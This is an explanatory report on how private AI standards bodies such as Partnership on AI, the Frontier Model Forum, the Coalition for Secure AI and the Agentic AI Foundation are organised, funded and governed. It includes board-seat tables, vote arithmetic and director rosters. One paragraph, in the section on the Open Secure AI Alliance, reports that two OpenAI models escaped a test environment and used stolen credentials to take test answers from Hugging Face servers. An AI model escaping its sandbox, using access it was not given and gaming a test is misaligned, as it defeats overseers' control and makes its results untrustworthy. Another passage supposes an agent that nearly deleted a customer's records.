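# Private AI standards bodies: who governs them and what they do

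## What is a private AI standards body, and how does it differ from a regulator?

A private AI standards body is a non-governmental organisation that writes rules, specifications or tests for artificial intelligence, which companies follow by choice. Some are charities and some are business associations. Several are not separately incorporated and work inside a larger non-profit. Technology companies helped found most of them. The standards bodies cover subjects ranging from the security of AI software to the labelling of synthetic images and the severe risks that the most capable models may pose. A regulator also sets rules for AI, but it acts under a statute, and a company that disobeys it can face a fine or an order to keep a product off the market.

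Suppose a company sells an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to operate other software. This agent reads a customer's invoices and pays them. A bank is thinking of buying it and asks for evidence that it is secure.

The agent probably reaches the bank's accounting system through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data that the AI developer Anthropic released in November 2024. MCP's maintainers work under the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a consortium within the Linux Foundation, the large non-profit behind much of the world's open-source software. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026), a progress report by David Nalley, an Amazon Web Services director who chairs the AAIF's board, describes a known weak point in the protocol. Developers usually register an ordinary web application with a service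 before it requests access, so the service knows who is asking. MCP has to connect clients and servers that have never dealt with each other, and without that registration an attacker can more easily trick a user into granting access. The maintainers are working on a standard way for clients to publish their identity, registries of trusted parties, and tests of whether software follows the protocol correctly.

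Following MCP exactly would still leave the bank with questions about the model itself. The Coalition for Secure AI, another consortium, works on ways to record who trained a model and whether anyone has tampered with it since. It also works on a checklist and scorecard for a company's readiness. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation offers a testing toolkit. The company could also hire an auditor to certify it against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. All of this is optional, but if the company adapted the agent to decide who gets a loan, the European Union's AI Act would class that use as high-risk and require cybersecurity, whether or not the bank had asked for it.

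Nobody coordinates these schemes. The Coalition for Secure AI says it exists partly because developers face "a patchwork of guidelines and standards which are often inconsistent and siloed", but it has also added to them.

### Four kinds of organisation

A legislature creates a regulator and gives it its powers. Companies can answer a regulator's consultations, lobby it and sue it, but they have no vote on its rules. The European Union has had an AI statute since 2024, with fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches. The US Congress has not yet created a dedicated AI regulator, but there are three proposals to do so, one of them still a discussion draft. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would set up the regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government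 block dangerous ones.

The proposals differ in how closely the government would oversee AI companies. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI developers to test models before even internal use. The MONITOR Act would ban releasing an advanced model without approval, which Hashim and colleagues see as writing the Trump administration's current practice into law. The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Both MONITOR and FRONTIER would leave testing to independent verification organisations, so a regulator with the power to block a product may still depend on private bodies for the technical work.

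A formal standards organisation has no such power. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both in Geneva, have one national body per country as members, such as the British Standards Institution in ISO. An expert who wants to work on an ISO standard normally joins through the national body, and the countries vote on the result. The European organisations CEN and CENELEC have a similar structure, and the European Commission can ask them to write harmonised standards. Companies that follow these standards are presumed to comply with EU law. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is instead a professional association in which individuals and companies take part directly.

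ISO and consortia are both private in the sense of being non-governmental, but ISO has national representation and the legal standing that comes with it. For instance, World Trade Organization rules oblige governments, with some exceptions, to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards. Ignoring an ISO standard is not in itself illegal, though a firm that does so may lose a customer who wants to see a certificate. If a firm ignores a harmonised standard, it has to prove in some other way that it meets the law.

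A private AI standards body is a foundation or consortium that companies, sometimes with universities and charities, create by agreement. It needs no statute, and countries don't send delegations. Each body also sets its own rules for who can take part. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, ties membership to "frontier" models, which it defines as general-purpose models that outperform all others that have been widely deployed for at least twelve months. This threshold rises as older models improve. The Coalition for Secure AI is much more open, and anyone who signs its licence agreement may contribute to its public projects. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which writes specifications for tracing where a photograph or video came from, has three levels of membership. According to C2PA (2025), the top level is by invitation, the middle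 level is by application, and the lowest is open to all.

The consequences of ignoring a consortium's rule depend on the kind of rule. A firm that ignores a widely used connection protocol has trouble connecting to products that rely on it. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) reported at its launch that developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers by December 2025, and an agent that cannot use the protocol cannot easily reach them. Firms face no comparable market pressure to follow a safety practice. A developer that skips a recommended test for dangerous capabilities loses no connections and saves the cost of the test. Customers, insurers or investors may object if they find out, but the consortium itself can ordinarily do little more than end a firm's membership or withhold a certificate.

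A consortium's text can, however, gain the status of a formal standard. OASIS Open, the non-profit that hosts the Coalition for Secure AI, describes the process in its handbook for open projects. A document advances from Project Specification Draft to Project Specification, then to Candidate OASIS Standard and OASIS Standard. OASIS may then submit it to ISO, the IEC or the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. The project's governing board decides whether to take each of the early steps, which require fourteen days' notice to the project's participants. Countries may therefore vote on a text that a group of sponsoring companies drafted.

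A self-regulatory organisation makes rules for its own industry and can compel firms to follow them. The usual American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms. Its member firms fund it, but a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules. A firm that wants to sell securities to the public generally has to join, and FINRA can fine, suspend or expel it. That power depends on federal law, without which firms could leave FINRA and keep trading, as they could with a trade association.

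Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are modeling their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI on FINRA. However, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plan has no government oversight and that enforcement powers are still undecided. On those terms, the body would be a consortium.

### Legal forms and whose interests they serve

Most of these bodies are American, and US tax law sorts non-profits by their purpose. A 501(c)(3) organisation is a charity. The bylaws of OWASP, a software security foundation, use the typical wording that its purposes are exclusively "charitable and educational". Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, the charity must serve the public, not operate for the private benefit of insiders, lobby only within limits and stay out of election campaigns.

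Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, universities and civil society groups, has this form. According to its *Transparency and Governance*, the organisation classes its main corporate income as charitable contributions that donors cannot earmark, because a company that paid for a particular programme might gain undue influence over it.

A 501(c)(6) organisation is a business league, a category that includes chambers of commerce, and its job is to improve conditions for a whole line of business rather than a single member. MLCommons, which runs benchmarks for AI hardware and software, and the Frontier Model Forum are both business leagues. ProPublica's *Mlcommons Association*, an entry in a database of tax filings, notes that donations to MLCommons are not tax-deductible. The Forum says it does not lobby, but that is its own policy, which it could change, because business leagues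 may lobby much more freely than charities.

These forms affect whose interests a director may put first. A charity's director has to pursue its public purpose even when doing so disadvantages the companies that fund it. A business league may lawfully pursue the common interest of its industry, and its tax category does not require the board to choose the public's interest when the two conflict.

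However, a body's legal form limits what its directors can openly vote for more than it predicts how they will vote. Business leagues can adopt public missions. Cause IQ's profile *Mlcommons Association* lists increasing AI's positive impact on society among the body's aims. Charities can also have company executives on their boards, as Partnership on AI did from the start.

In a hosted project, the consortium with the familiar name is separate from the corporation with the legal duties, and the arrangement varies. The Coalition for Secure AI is a project of OASIS Open and works under its project rules. C2PA belongs to the Joint Development Foundation, which C2PA's *About* identifies as a 501(c)(6). The Joint Development Foundation sets up each project as a "series" of a limited liability company, in effect a separate compartment with its own governance, membership and scope of work. The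 Agentic AI Foundation, despite its name, is a "directed fund" under the Linux Foundation, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*. For another such fund, the Linux Foundation's *The Confidential Computing Consortium Fund Directed Fund Participation Agreement* states the purpose as raising, budgeting and spending money in support of technical projects.

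A hosted project gets a bank account, staff, contracts and a patent policy without having to incorporate, but it is also subject to an authority above its own board. The OASIS bylaws place all corporate powers with the OASIS board or under its direction, and they prohibit any activity that a 501(c)(6) may not carry on. OASIS leaves everyday matters to a project's sponsors, but its staff can declare the project dormant or complete if the project's board becomes inactive.

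AI Verify Foundation fits neither American category. Its *About the Foundation* page describes it as a not-for-profit and a wholly owned subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the Singapore government agency for the digital economy. Companies join as members and help guide it. Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023) announced at the launch that premier members, including Salesforce, would steer its direction, with more than 50 general members below them. Its tests are voluntary, which makes it comparable to the American consortia, but the state owns it, so it is private only in a loose sense.

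### Boards, technical committees and advisory councils

The board is the group with final authority over an organisation or project. It typically approves the strategy and budget and is legally accountable for the organisation. Directors of a corporation have fiduciary duties, meaning they must act in its interest rather than their own or their employer's. This can be awkward for directors who represent companies, since they owe a duty to an organisation other than the one that pays their salary.

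Experts on a technical committee draft or review the standards. In the Coalition for Secure AI, the technical steering committee oversees technical direction, releases and workstreams, and advises the project governing board. The board approves official work products and can decline to publish what the experts write. At the Agentic AI Foundation, the board appointed a technical committee to set requirements for new projects and review applications. Nalley says anyone may watch the committee's meetings.

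An advisory council only advises the board, which may ignore its advice. The Coalition for Secure AI's governing board may form one if it sees a need. Councils can provide knowledge that company engineers lack, but they can also make a body look more respectable without giving council members any control. When an organisation points to the professors and campaigners on its council, it is worth checking whether the council votes on anything.

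A governing body's name is not a reliable guide to its role. The Frontier Model Forum calls its board an operating board. C2PA's steering committee is its board, which controls the project's business, legal and financial affairs and has the final say on publishing specifications, whereas the Coalition for Secure AI's technical steering committee is a technical committee. Boards also differ in how much detailed work they control. Partnership on AI's directors approve the overall research framework but do not decide the findings of individual projects, a rule that protects conclusions unwelcome to the founding companies.

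### The main bodies, 2016 to 2026

| Body | Founded | Legal form | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | 2016 | 501(c)(3) charity | Responsible AI in general |
| MLCommons | 2020 | 501(c)(6) business league | Benchmarks and datasets |
| C2PA | 2021 | Hosted project, Joint Development Foundation | Origin and editing history of media |
| AI Verify Foundation | 2023 | Non-profit subsidiary of a Singapore government agency | Testing tools for AI governance |
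| Frontier Model Forum | 2023 | 501(c)(6) business league | Safety and security of the most capable models |
| Coalition for Secure AI | 2024 | Hosted project, OASIS Open | Security of AI systems |
| Agentic AI Foundation | 2025 | Directed fund, Linux Foundation | Protocols and tools for AI agents |

Partnership on AI is the only American charity in the table. MLCommons and the Frontier Model Forum are business leagues, a legal form meant for serving an industry. The three hosted projects are also part of business leagues, including the Linux Foundation, so five of the seven bodies depend on this legal form.

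Partnership on AI came first and had the widest remit. Technology companies, civil society organisations and academic institutions founded it, with multi-year grants from Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google/DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft. Its role was to bring together people who disagreed about AI and to publish research and recommendations.

The bodies that followed mostly took on smaller tasks that were easier to check. MLCommons measures how well AI systems perform. On 15 September 2020 it filed a notice, recorded in the Federal Register (2025), under a US law that reduces the antitrust risk when competitors do joint research. Rivals who write common rules together always run some of that risk. In February 2021 Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the image-verification company Truepic founded C2PA. Adobe had led one earlier effort on the provenance of media, and Microsoft and the BBC had led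 another. C2PA (2021) presented the new coalition as a way to combine their specifications.

Two more bodies, the AI Verify Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum, appeared in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a general political issue. IMDA launched the AI Verify Foundation in June. Its testing framework is an exception to the trend toward narrower subjects because it covers a broad set of ethical principles. IMDA's *Responsible AI boosts consumer trust and business growth in Singapore* (2024) explains that the framework aligns these principles with those of the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. The Frontier Model Forum focuses on severe risks to public safety, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats. The Coalition for Secure AI, which followed in 2024, focuses on the security of AI systems in ordinary business use.

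The Agentic AI Foundation opened on 9 December 2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block handed over software and specifications for AI agents that they had each developed. By late February 2026 another 97 companies had joined, bringing the total to 146 members, and the board had set up seven working groups on subjects from identity and trust to agentic commerce.

The subjects probably narrowed because competitors can agree on a file format or a login procedure without first agreeing on what AI should be for, and because engineers can see whether a specification works. The newer bodies did not replace the older ones. Microsoft, for example, helped fund Partnership on AI at its start, co-founded C2PA and is a top-tier member of the Agentic AI Foundation.

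In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

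## How are seats on the board allotted?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a self-regulatory body, and its bylaws or charter will need to set out who may sit on the board and who chooses them. Existing AI bodies have very different rules. Partnership on AI balances companies against non-profits on its board. The Frontier Model Forum reserves its board for member companies, while the Coalition for Secure AI and the Agentic AI Foundation give seats to organisations that pay for them. A government agency owns the AI Verify Foundation.

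How board members hold their seats matters as well as who they are. A professor with a fixed term can vote against the sponsors and keep the seat, while one who was picked by the sponsors and needs them to renew the appointment could lose it, although a website would list both under "academia". Many seats belong to a company, which can send a different employee to the next meeting.

### Equal numbers of companies and non-profits

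Partnership on AI's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from for-profit companies and not-for-profit organisations. The board began with six company seats, one each for Apple, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft, and one shared by Google and DeepMind. The organisation recruited six more directors from civil society, universities and philanthropy.

Google and DeepMind, both owned by Alphabet, share one seat, which rotates between them each year. If each had had its own seat, Alphabet would have held two of seven company votes, and the Partnership would have needed a seventh non-profit director to keep the number of company and non-profit directors equal. Any body that gives each member one vote has to decide whether a subsidiary counts as a separate member, and has to decide again whenever one member buys another.

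Parity is good for legitimacy. If all twelve directors vote and a majority approves a research strategy, at least one person from outside industry has agreed to it. Small organisations also get votes that they could not afford in some consortia. Companies, however, can fund an organisation and still be outvoted in it. They may then save their most sensitive information and most senior people for a forum where they have more control.

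Partnership on AI classifies its directors by the kind of organisation they represent, so the design also depends on how independent not-for-profit organisations are of industry. The not-for-profit category covers a civil liberties group, but also a university whose AI laboratory relies on corporate grants. A stricter rule would classify directors by whether any company affected by the body's recommendations employs or pays them, though this would be harder to check and to satisfy.

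The Partnership's published summary of its bylaws gives the ratio of seats but not the procedure for picking directors. At many American charities, the sitting directors elect their successors. On a board split equally between companies and non-profits, that method would give companies half the votes on who represents the non-profits, enough to block a candidate they found too hostile. The non-profits would have the same power over company candidates, but it would probably be less useful to them, since a company can usually offer another executive with much the same views.

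Joining the Partnership is separate from governing it. Companies and other organisations can apply to become Partners at any time, and the board must approve each application. For-profit Partners make a yearly charitable contribution. The published rules do not give them a board seat in return, and the Partnership says that Partners "collectively contribute, but never individually dictate".

### Member companies only

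The Frontier Model Forum's operating board consists entirely of representatives of its member organisations. The board oversees an executive director, and members' fees fund the organisation. Only developers of frontier models qualify for membership, so a university or a consumer group cannot have a vote on the board.

This design brings commitment and expertise. The companies that build the most capable models have much of the practical knowledge about testing them for dangerous abilities. A director who works for one of those companies can say whether a proposed test is feasible, and can often get the company to run it. Competitors may also discuss security weaknesses more freely in a small group whose members all have similar secrets to protect.

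The same directors share some interests that the public does not. Their employers would all save money if a recommended test were cheaper, and would all face awkward questions if the Forum published a comparison of their safety practices. Rivalry between them gives the public some protection, but only where the companies disagree, as they may when a developer with strong safeguards wants a standard that its competitors would struggle to meet.

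At its launch in July 2023, the Frontier Model Forum announced that it would bring in outside advice by establishing an advisory board "over the coming months". The board's members would come from a range of backgrounds and help guide the Forum's strategy and priorities. The founding companies would separately set up a charter, funding and an executive board, and would consult civil society and governments. That October, when the Forum appointed its first executive director, Reuters (2023) reported that the advisory board was still to come.

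The Frontier Model Forum was more specific in a 2024 version of its governance page, where it wrote that a "global advisory board" including leaders from academia and civil society would inform its work. By September 2026 it had removed that sentence but had not changed the preceding one, on the executive director and the operating board. The newer page does not explain the removal, and none of these pages names anyone who served on an advisory board or reports that the Forum appointed one.

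The Forum still lists sharing information with government, academia and civil society among its main tasks, and still commits to working with people outside the industry. An advisory board would not have changed the voting, but it would have let some outsiders regularly question the companies' representatives and resign publicly if the answers were poor.

### Seats that come with sponsorship

Some consortia give a vote to every organisation that pays for one. The Coalition for Secure AI's project governing board has one voting representative from each sponsor and one from the technical steering committee. The coalition says it needs a core group of organisations to fund it because technical participation is free.

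The Coalition's formula comes from its host, OASIS, whose *Open Project Rules* (2022) let each sponsor of a project appoint one voting member of the board. The sponsor must have paid its dues, and both the company and its representative must sign the project's licence agreement for contributors. The seat belongs to the sponsor, which can replace its representative by written notice, so an employee who voted against the company's wishes could lose the seat before the next vote.

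OASIS does not limit the number of sponsors in this formula, so the board grows with the project's funding. A board can adopt a rule that members who are repeatedly absent lose their votes until they start attending again, so that a large number of inactive sponsors can't prevent a quorum.

OASIS requires only that the technical committee elect or appoint an "expert representative" to its additional board seat, and that person need not be an outsider. Most ways of joining the committee depend on the sponsors. A governance document of the Coalition for Secure AI allows each premier and founding sponsor to name one committee member. The governing board appoints the non-sponsor members from universities, non-profits and government, and the number of active workstreams limits how many there can be. The Coalition had four workstreams in July 2026, when the committee's two chairs worked for IBM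 and Anthropic.

The committee could thus send a sponsor's employee to the board as its expert. If it sent a professor instead, the sponsors would already have approved that professor for the committee by consensus. This requirement probably gives each sponsor something close to a veto, so a researcher who has embarrassed one of them could have trouble joining the committee.

In OASIS projects without a technical committee, the board may instead appoint one or two voting experts from among the project's contributors. Boards of projects with or without a committee can also add non-voting expert seats.

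#### The price of a seat at the Agentic AI Foundation

The Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after the Model Context Protocol, also ties seats to payment, but it lists four tiers, with different prices for different amounts of influence. The lower price in the table is for companies that belong to the Linux Foundation, which hosts the Agentic AI Foundation.

| Tier | Price | Board representation |
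|---|---|---|
| Platinum, at most eight members | $350,000 or $370,000 | A guaranteed seat each |
| Gold | $200,000 or $220,000 | A shared seat, filled by election |
| Silver | $5,000 to $95,000, depending on size | None listed |
| Associate, for approved non-profits, universities and government bodies | Free | None, and no vote |

Silver members pay according to headcount. A company with fewer than 100 employees pays $5,000 if it is already a Linux Foundation member, and one with 5,000 or more pays $75,000. The count covers the whole corporate group, so a small subsidiary of a large company pays the large company's rate.

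The Platinum package includes a guaranteed board seat and eligibility for every standing committee, along with up to six blog posts a year, prominent placement in publicity and invitations to give keynote speeches. All eight places are taken, so a ninth company cannot currently buy a guaranteed seat. Nalley explains that the eight Platinum members also staff the technical committee, with one representative each.

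Gold members nominate candidates for their shared seat and elect one of them. In January 2026 an engineering executive from Shopify joined the board to represent them. The following month Nalley named eighteen companies among the new Gold members, including American Express, JPMorgan Chase, Huawei and Red Hat. At the lower list price, those eighteen would pay a total of $3.6 million and share one seat, while the eight Platinum members would pay $2.8 million and have eight seats.

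Not all Linux Foundation projects divide their seats this way. The charter of FINOS (2024), a Linux Foundation project for open-source software in finance, lets Gold members elect one director for every three Gold members, up to five, so eighteen Gold members would have five seats. The charter also requires the number of Platinum members to be at least seven below the board's maximum size. That maximum was initially 22, so Platinum members could hold at most 15 of 22 seats, or 68%. At the Agentic AI Foundation, Platinum members hold eight of nine seats, or 89%, if only Platinum and Gold seats have votes.

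The Foundation's membership has kept growing below the top tier. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) put the total at 190 organisations in May 2026, after a quarter in which four Gold, 27 Silver and 12 Associate members joined. The newcomers included national laboratories, government agencies and universities. The new Associates can propose working groups and take part in technical discussions, but they have no say in who runs the Foundation.

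There is a reasonable argument for selling influence this way. The Platinum companies each pay the most, and several maintain products that would break if the protocols changed carelessly. A board of nine can also meet and make decisions, which a board of 190 could not. But a university may understand the security of AI agents better than some of the companies on the board, and the seat rule doesn't account for that. The Foundation can also change the benefits of each tier at any time, subject to its charter, so a company that buys a Gold membership for its vote has limited assurance of what that vote will be worth later.

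The AI Alliance, which promotes open-source AI, uses similar tiers for political work. It consists of two closely linked non-profits, each with its own governing board. In the association that handles policy, Platinum members get a seat on the policy steering committee and Gold members get a vote for that committee, according to the AI Alliance. Their dues fund public campaigns and the education of Congress and federal agencies. This is ordinary for an advocacy group, since nobody expects its positions to be neutral, but selling votes on documents is harder to justify when a body presents them as standards for everyone.

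C2PA fills its top membership tier by invitation, while other consortia set a price for theirs. Invitations can bring in a broadcaster or camera maker whose cooperation the specification needs, but they also let insiders keep out a critic who is willing to pay. MLCommons is a business league, a legal form that requires no outside directors, so companies may lawfully sit on its board even if its benchmarks rank their chips.

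### A government as the owner

Singapore's IMDA owns all of the AI Verify Foundation, and an owner can ordinarily appoint and dismiss the directors of such a subsidiary. The Foundation's corporate members can influence what it does, but IMDA keeps ultimate control.

State ownership protects a body from sponsors who threaten to leave and withdraw their funding, as they can in the American consortia. A government agency can also keep testing tools close to what regulators expect, and its officials answer to ministers. But the body then depends on one government. If Singapore's priorities changed, the Foundation's would probably change too, and the companies and foreign users who had built its tests into their products would have no vote. Other countries may also hesitate to adopt a testing framework that another state controls.

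### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026 to develop open tools that protect AI systems and use AI to defend other software. Six days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to take test answers from the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that the alliance grew from about two dozen members to more than 120 by 4 August. Its members included Intel, Visa and BlackRock, but not Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

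The alliance was already drafting rules by then. Its first proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, warn those affected and recommend controls when the same failure recurred. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, and anyone could comment on the text through GitHub, a website for sharing code.

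SAFE shows why a body like this needs to decide early how it will allot seats. Suppose a cloud provider discovers that an AI agent running on its servers nearly deleted a customer's records. Under the proposal, a review could draw on logs, prompts, system configurations and a full timeline of the incident. Before handing these over, the provider would want to know whether a competitor will help decide who sees them, and who can overrule a finding that its own controls failed. The proposed members include model developers, their customers, independent researchers and government organisations, who would answer those questions differently.

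The alliance moved to the Linux Foundation in September, and the foundation issued a press release about the move on the 14th (Linux Foundation, 2026). Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) describes this as a transfer to "neutral governance", intended to help competing companies work together. The move should reassure companies that did not want to contribute to a project run by Nvidia, which sells chips to many of them and competes with some.

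In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, set out the alliance's mission and the SAFE proposal, but no charter, board or voting rule. It invited companies, researchers and governments to join and linked to a Linux Foundation enrolment form. The Linux Foundation connection does not show how the alliance will allot seats, because the foundation's projects do so in very different ways. The alliance could have eight permanent corporate seats, like the Agentic AI Foundation, or a larger elected group, like FINOS. It could also reserve seats for the independent researchers it hopes to attract.

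Publishing a seat rule late lets the founders first see who joins and what the work requires. But the early participants usually write the rule, and by then they have an interest in keeping their influence.

### Counting the votes

A simple calculation shows how much the designs differ. It compares a 12-seat parity board, a 12-seat members-only board, and a board of 30 sponsors and one expert from the technical committee. It assumes that all the sponsors are companies, the expert is an outsider, and every director votes. A motion passes if more than half the board supports it.

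| Board | Company votes | Other votes | Companies' share | Votes needed | Can companies pass a motion alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 6 | 6 | 50% | 7 | No |
| Members only | 12 | 0 | 100% | 7 | Yes |
| Sponsors plus one expert | 30 | 1 | 96.8% | 16 | Yes |

On the parity board, the six company directors voting together are one vote short of a majority, so they need at least one non-profit director to pass a motion. The non-profit directors likewise need at least one company director, which means either group can block the other. With a two-thirds threshold, a motion would need eight votes, and the companies would need two non-profit directors.

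The 30 sponsors on the 31-seat board can pass a motion by simple majority even if 14 of them join the expert in opposing it. A two-thirds threshold would require 21 votes, which the sponsors could still reach if nine of them voted against. Under a simple majority, the expert's vote changes the result only when the sponsors split 15 to 15. If each sponsor voted by tossing a coin, that would happen about 14% of the time. But sponsors share interests, so a tie is likely to be much rarer on the questions where an outsider's view would matter most.

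Companies can pass a motion without outside support whenever they hold more than half the seats. A consortium that gives each of its 30 sponsors a seat would need 30 outside members to prevent this, and a board of 60 would be hard to run. It could instead have the sponsors elect six representatives from among themselves and add six outsiders, but each sponsor would then lose its guaranteed vote, which is probably the main reason some of them pay.

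A group's share of the seats can also differ from its share of the votes at a meeting. If one non-profit director misses a meeting of the 12-seat parity board, and the bylaws count only the directors present, the companies have six of the 11 votes and can pass measures without non-profit support. Non-profit directors may miss more meetings because they often have smaller staffs and less time for board work than corporate executives. A parity board can guard against this imbalance by requiring a minimum attendance from each group, or a majority within each group for important decisions.

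A few members can pass a motion on a tiered board. If the Agentic AI Foundation's eight Platinum representatives and one Gold representative are the only voters, five companies can pass a motion by simple majority. Those five would be fewer than 3% of the 190 organisations that belonged to the Foundation in May 2026.

Decision procedures can make these figures matter less. OASIS wants its project boards to decide by consensus unless the rules call for a particular majority. Under consensus, a lone expert with a good objection can delay a decision that the sponsors could easily win in a vote. The expert loses this advantage when it would be most useful, because approving a project specification requires a formal vote with a special majority.

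OASIS also limits what a board majority can do. A project's board can clarify or narrow the binding scope of work in its charter, but it cannot widen it, even unanimously. Boards must publicly post the outcome of each meeting, and they should schedule meetings so that as many contributors as possible can attend. A contributor whom the board shuts out can appeal to OASIS staff. These rules don't give outsiders a vote, but they make it harder for sponsors to use their votes without outsiders noticing.

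### Which standards need outsiders on the board?

The case for company control is strongest when companies suffer the consequences of their own mistakes. If the sponsors of a connection protocol approve a bad design, their engineers have to fix it and their customers complain. The sponsors therefore have good reasons to listen to an expert with one vote out of 31, or with none. Adding directors from consumer groups might slow the work without improving the protocol much.

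Safety standards often lack that feedback. Suppose a board is deciding how thoroughly developers should test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The companies would pay for a stricter test, while most of the benefit would go to people who are not their customers and have no seat on the board. Companies have some incentive to be careful, since a disaster would damage the whole industry. But each would still save money by testing somewhat less than the public would want, and nobody on a members-only board represents the public.

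Outside directors may lack access to the models, which makes it hard for them to tell a real technical obstacle from an excuse. They may also disagree with one another. A researcher worried about weapons and a campaigner worried about discrimination might want to spend a limited testing budget on different things, and six company directors need only one of them on their side to win a vote.

No seat rule can make companies follow a voluntary standard. A parity board can stop companies from approving a weak rule in the body's name, but a company that loses too many votes can leave and help found a new body with a friendlier board.

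## Who are the directors?

Most directors of private AI standards bodies work for technology companies, typically as security chiefs, heads of product, research directors or policy executives. Partnership on AI, whose bylaws require equal numbers of company and non-profit directors, is the main exception. The table covers four bodies with public rosters, including OASIS Open, the non-profit that hosts the Coalition for Secure AI.

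| Employer | Partnership on AI, March 2026 (reconstructed) | Coalition for Secure AI, November 2026 | Agentic AI Foundation, July 2026 | OASIS Open, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | 6 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Other company | 2 | 27 | 3 | 1 |
| University or research institute | 2 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Civil society or other non-profit | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Government | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No employer listed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
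| Total | 17 | 43 | 8 | 9 |

An AI developer here is a company that trains and releases its own general-purpose models. That includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, IBM, Nvidia and Huawei, but not Intel, Cisco or Bloomberg. A stricter definition that left out IBM, Nvidia and Huawei would reduce the Coalition's developers from ten to seven, but wouldn't change the number of directors who work for companies. Foundations, think tanks, campaign groups and the BBC count as non-profits.

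### The people on each board

A pre-August 2025 version of the Partnership on AI's *Our Team* lists 18 directors. On 14 August 2025 the Partnership announced that three of them had finished their terms and three new directors had joined: Helen King, vice-president of responsibility at Google DeepMind; Roslyn Docktor, who leads technology policy at IBM; and Christina Colclough, who founded the Why Not Lab and advocates for workers in debates about digital technology. Apple's Jerremy Holland finished a term as chair in March 2026, which leaves 17 directors by this count.

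The older list has nine directors from companies and nine from non-profits, if the BBC, a public corporation, counts as a non-profit. The changes in August 2025 kept that balance if the Why Not Lab also counts as a non-profit. Without Holland, though, there would be eight directors from companies and nine from non-profits. Apple's seat may be vacant, Apple may have named a successor, or Holland may have kept a vote as chair emeritus. Docktor's place on the board is also uncertain, because Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* names only King and Colclough as new directors.

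Jatin Aythora, the director of BBC Research & Development, now chairs the Partnership on AI's board. The vice-chairs are Premkumar Natarajan, chief scientist at the bank Capital One, and Nicol Turner Lee, founder of the AI Equity Lab. When Holland was chair, the vice-chairs were Aythora and Joelle Pineau, a vice-president of AI research at Meta. AI developers held two of the three leadership posts then and hold none now, although they still have about a third of the board seats.

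The Coalition for Secure AI has by far the largest board. Its *Leadership Team* listed 43 people on 23 November 2026, plus a company, Cranium, with no person named. Companies employ 37 of the 43, or 86%. About a dozen of these companies are specialists, such as Zenity, Adversa AI and Irregular, that mainly sell ways to secure or supervise AI systems. Their interests differ from those of the ten developers, because a developer has to pay to follow demanding guidance, while a specialist can profit from guidance that recommends the kind of product it sells.

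David LaBianca of Google and Omar Santos of Cisco were co-chairs of this board in July 2026, according to the Coalition for Secure AI on GitHub. LaBianca was previously chief security architect at Goldman Sachs. Santos is an engineer who works on AI security and on how companies disclose vulnerabilities in their software. By November, Google's seat had passed to Amanda Walker, who leads the company's research on privacy, safety and security, and the roster listed only Santos as a co-chair.

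The Agentic AI Foundation listed eight people on its Governing Board in July 2026, all from companies. David Nalley of Amazon Web Services is the chair, and April Kyle Nassi, a manager in Google's open-source office, is the treasurer. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Cloudflare, Bloomberg and Shopify have one director each. Block, which co-founded the Foundation, had no director on the list, either because its seat was empty or because the list was incomplete. One of Block's engineers sits on the technical committee.

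OASIS Open elects its directors to two-year terms. OASIS's *Board of Directors* listed nine people in September 2025, including one from the University of Oslo and one from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The laboratory belongs to a university but works largely for the US government, so it could arguably go in a different row of the table. Three OASIS directors also appear on the Coalition's roster: Sarah Liang of the accounting firm EY, Jason Clinton of Anthropic and Daniel Rohrer of Nvidia. As the Coalition's host, OASIS has authority over it, so these three can help supervise a project they also help run. The overlap means some OASIS directors know the project well, but it also makes OASIS a less independent check on it.

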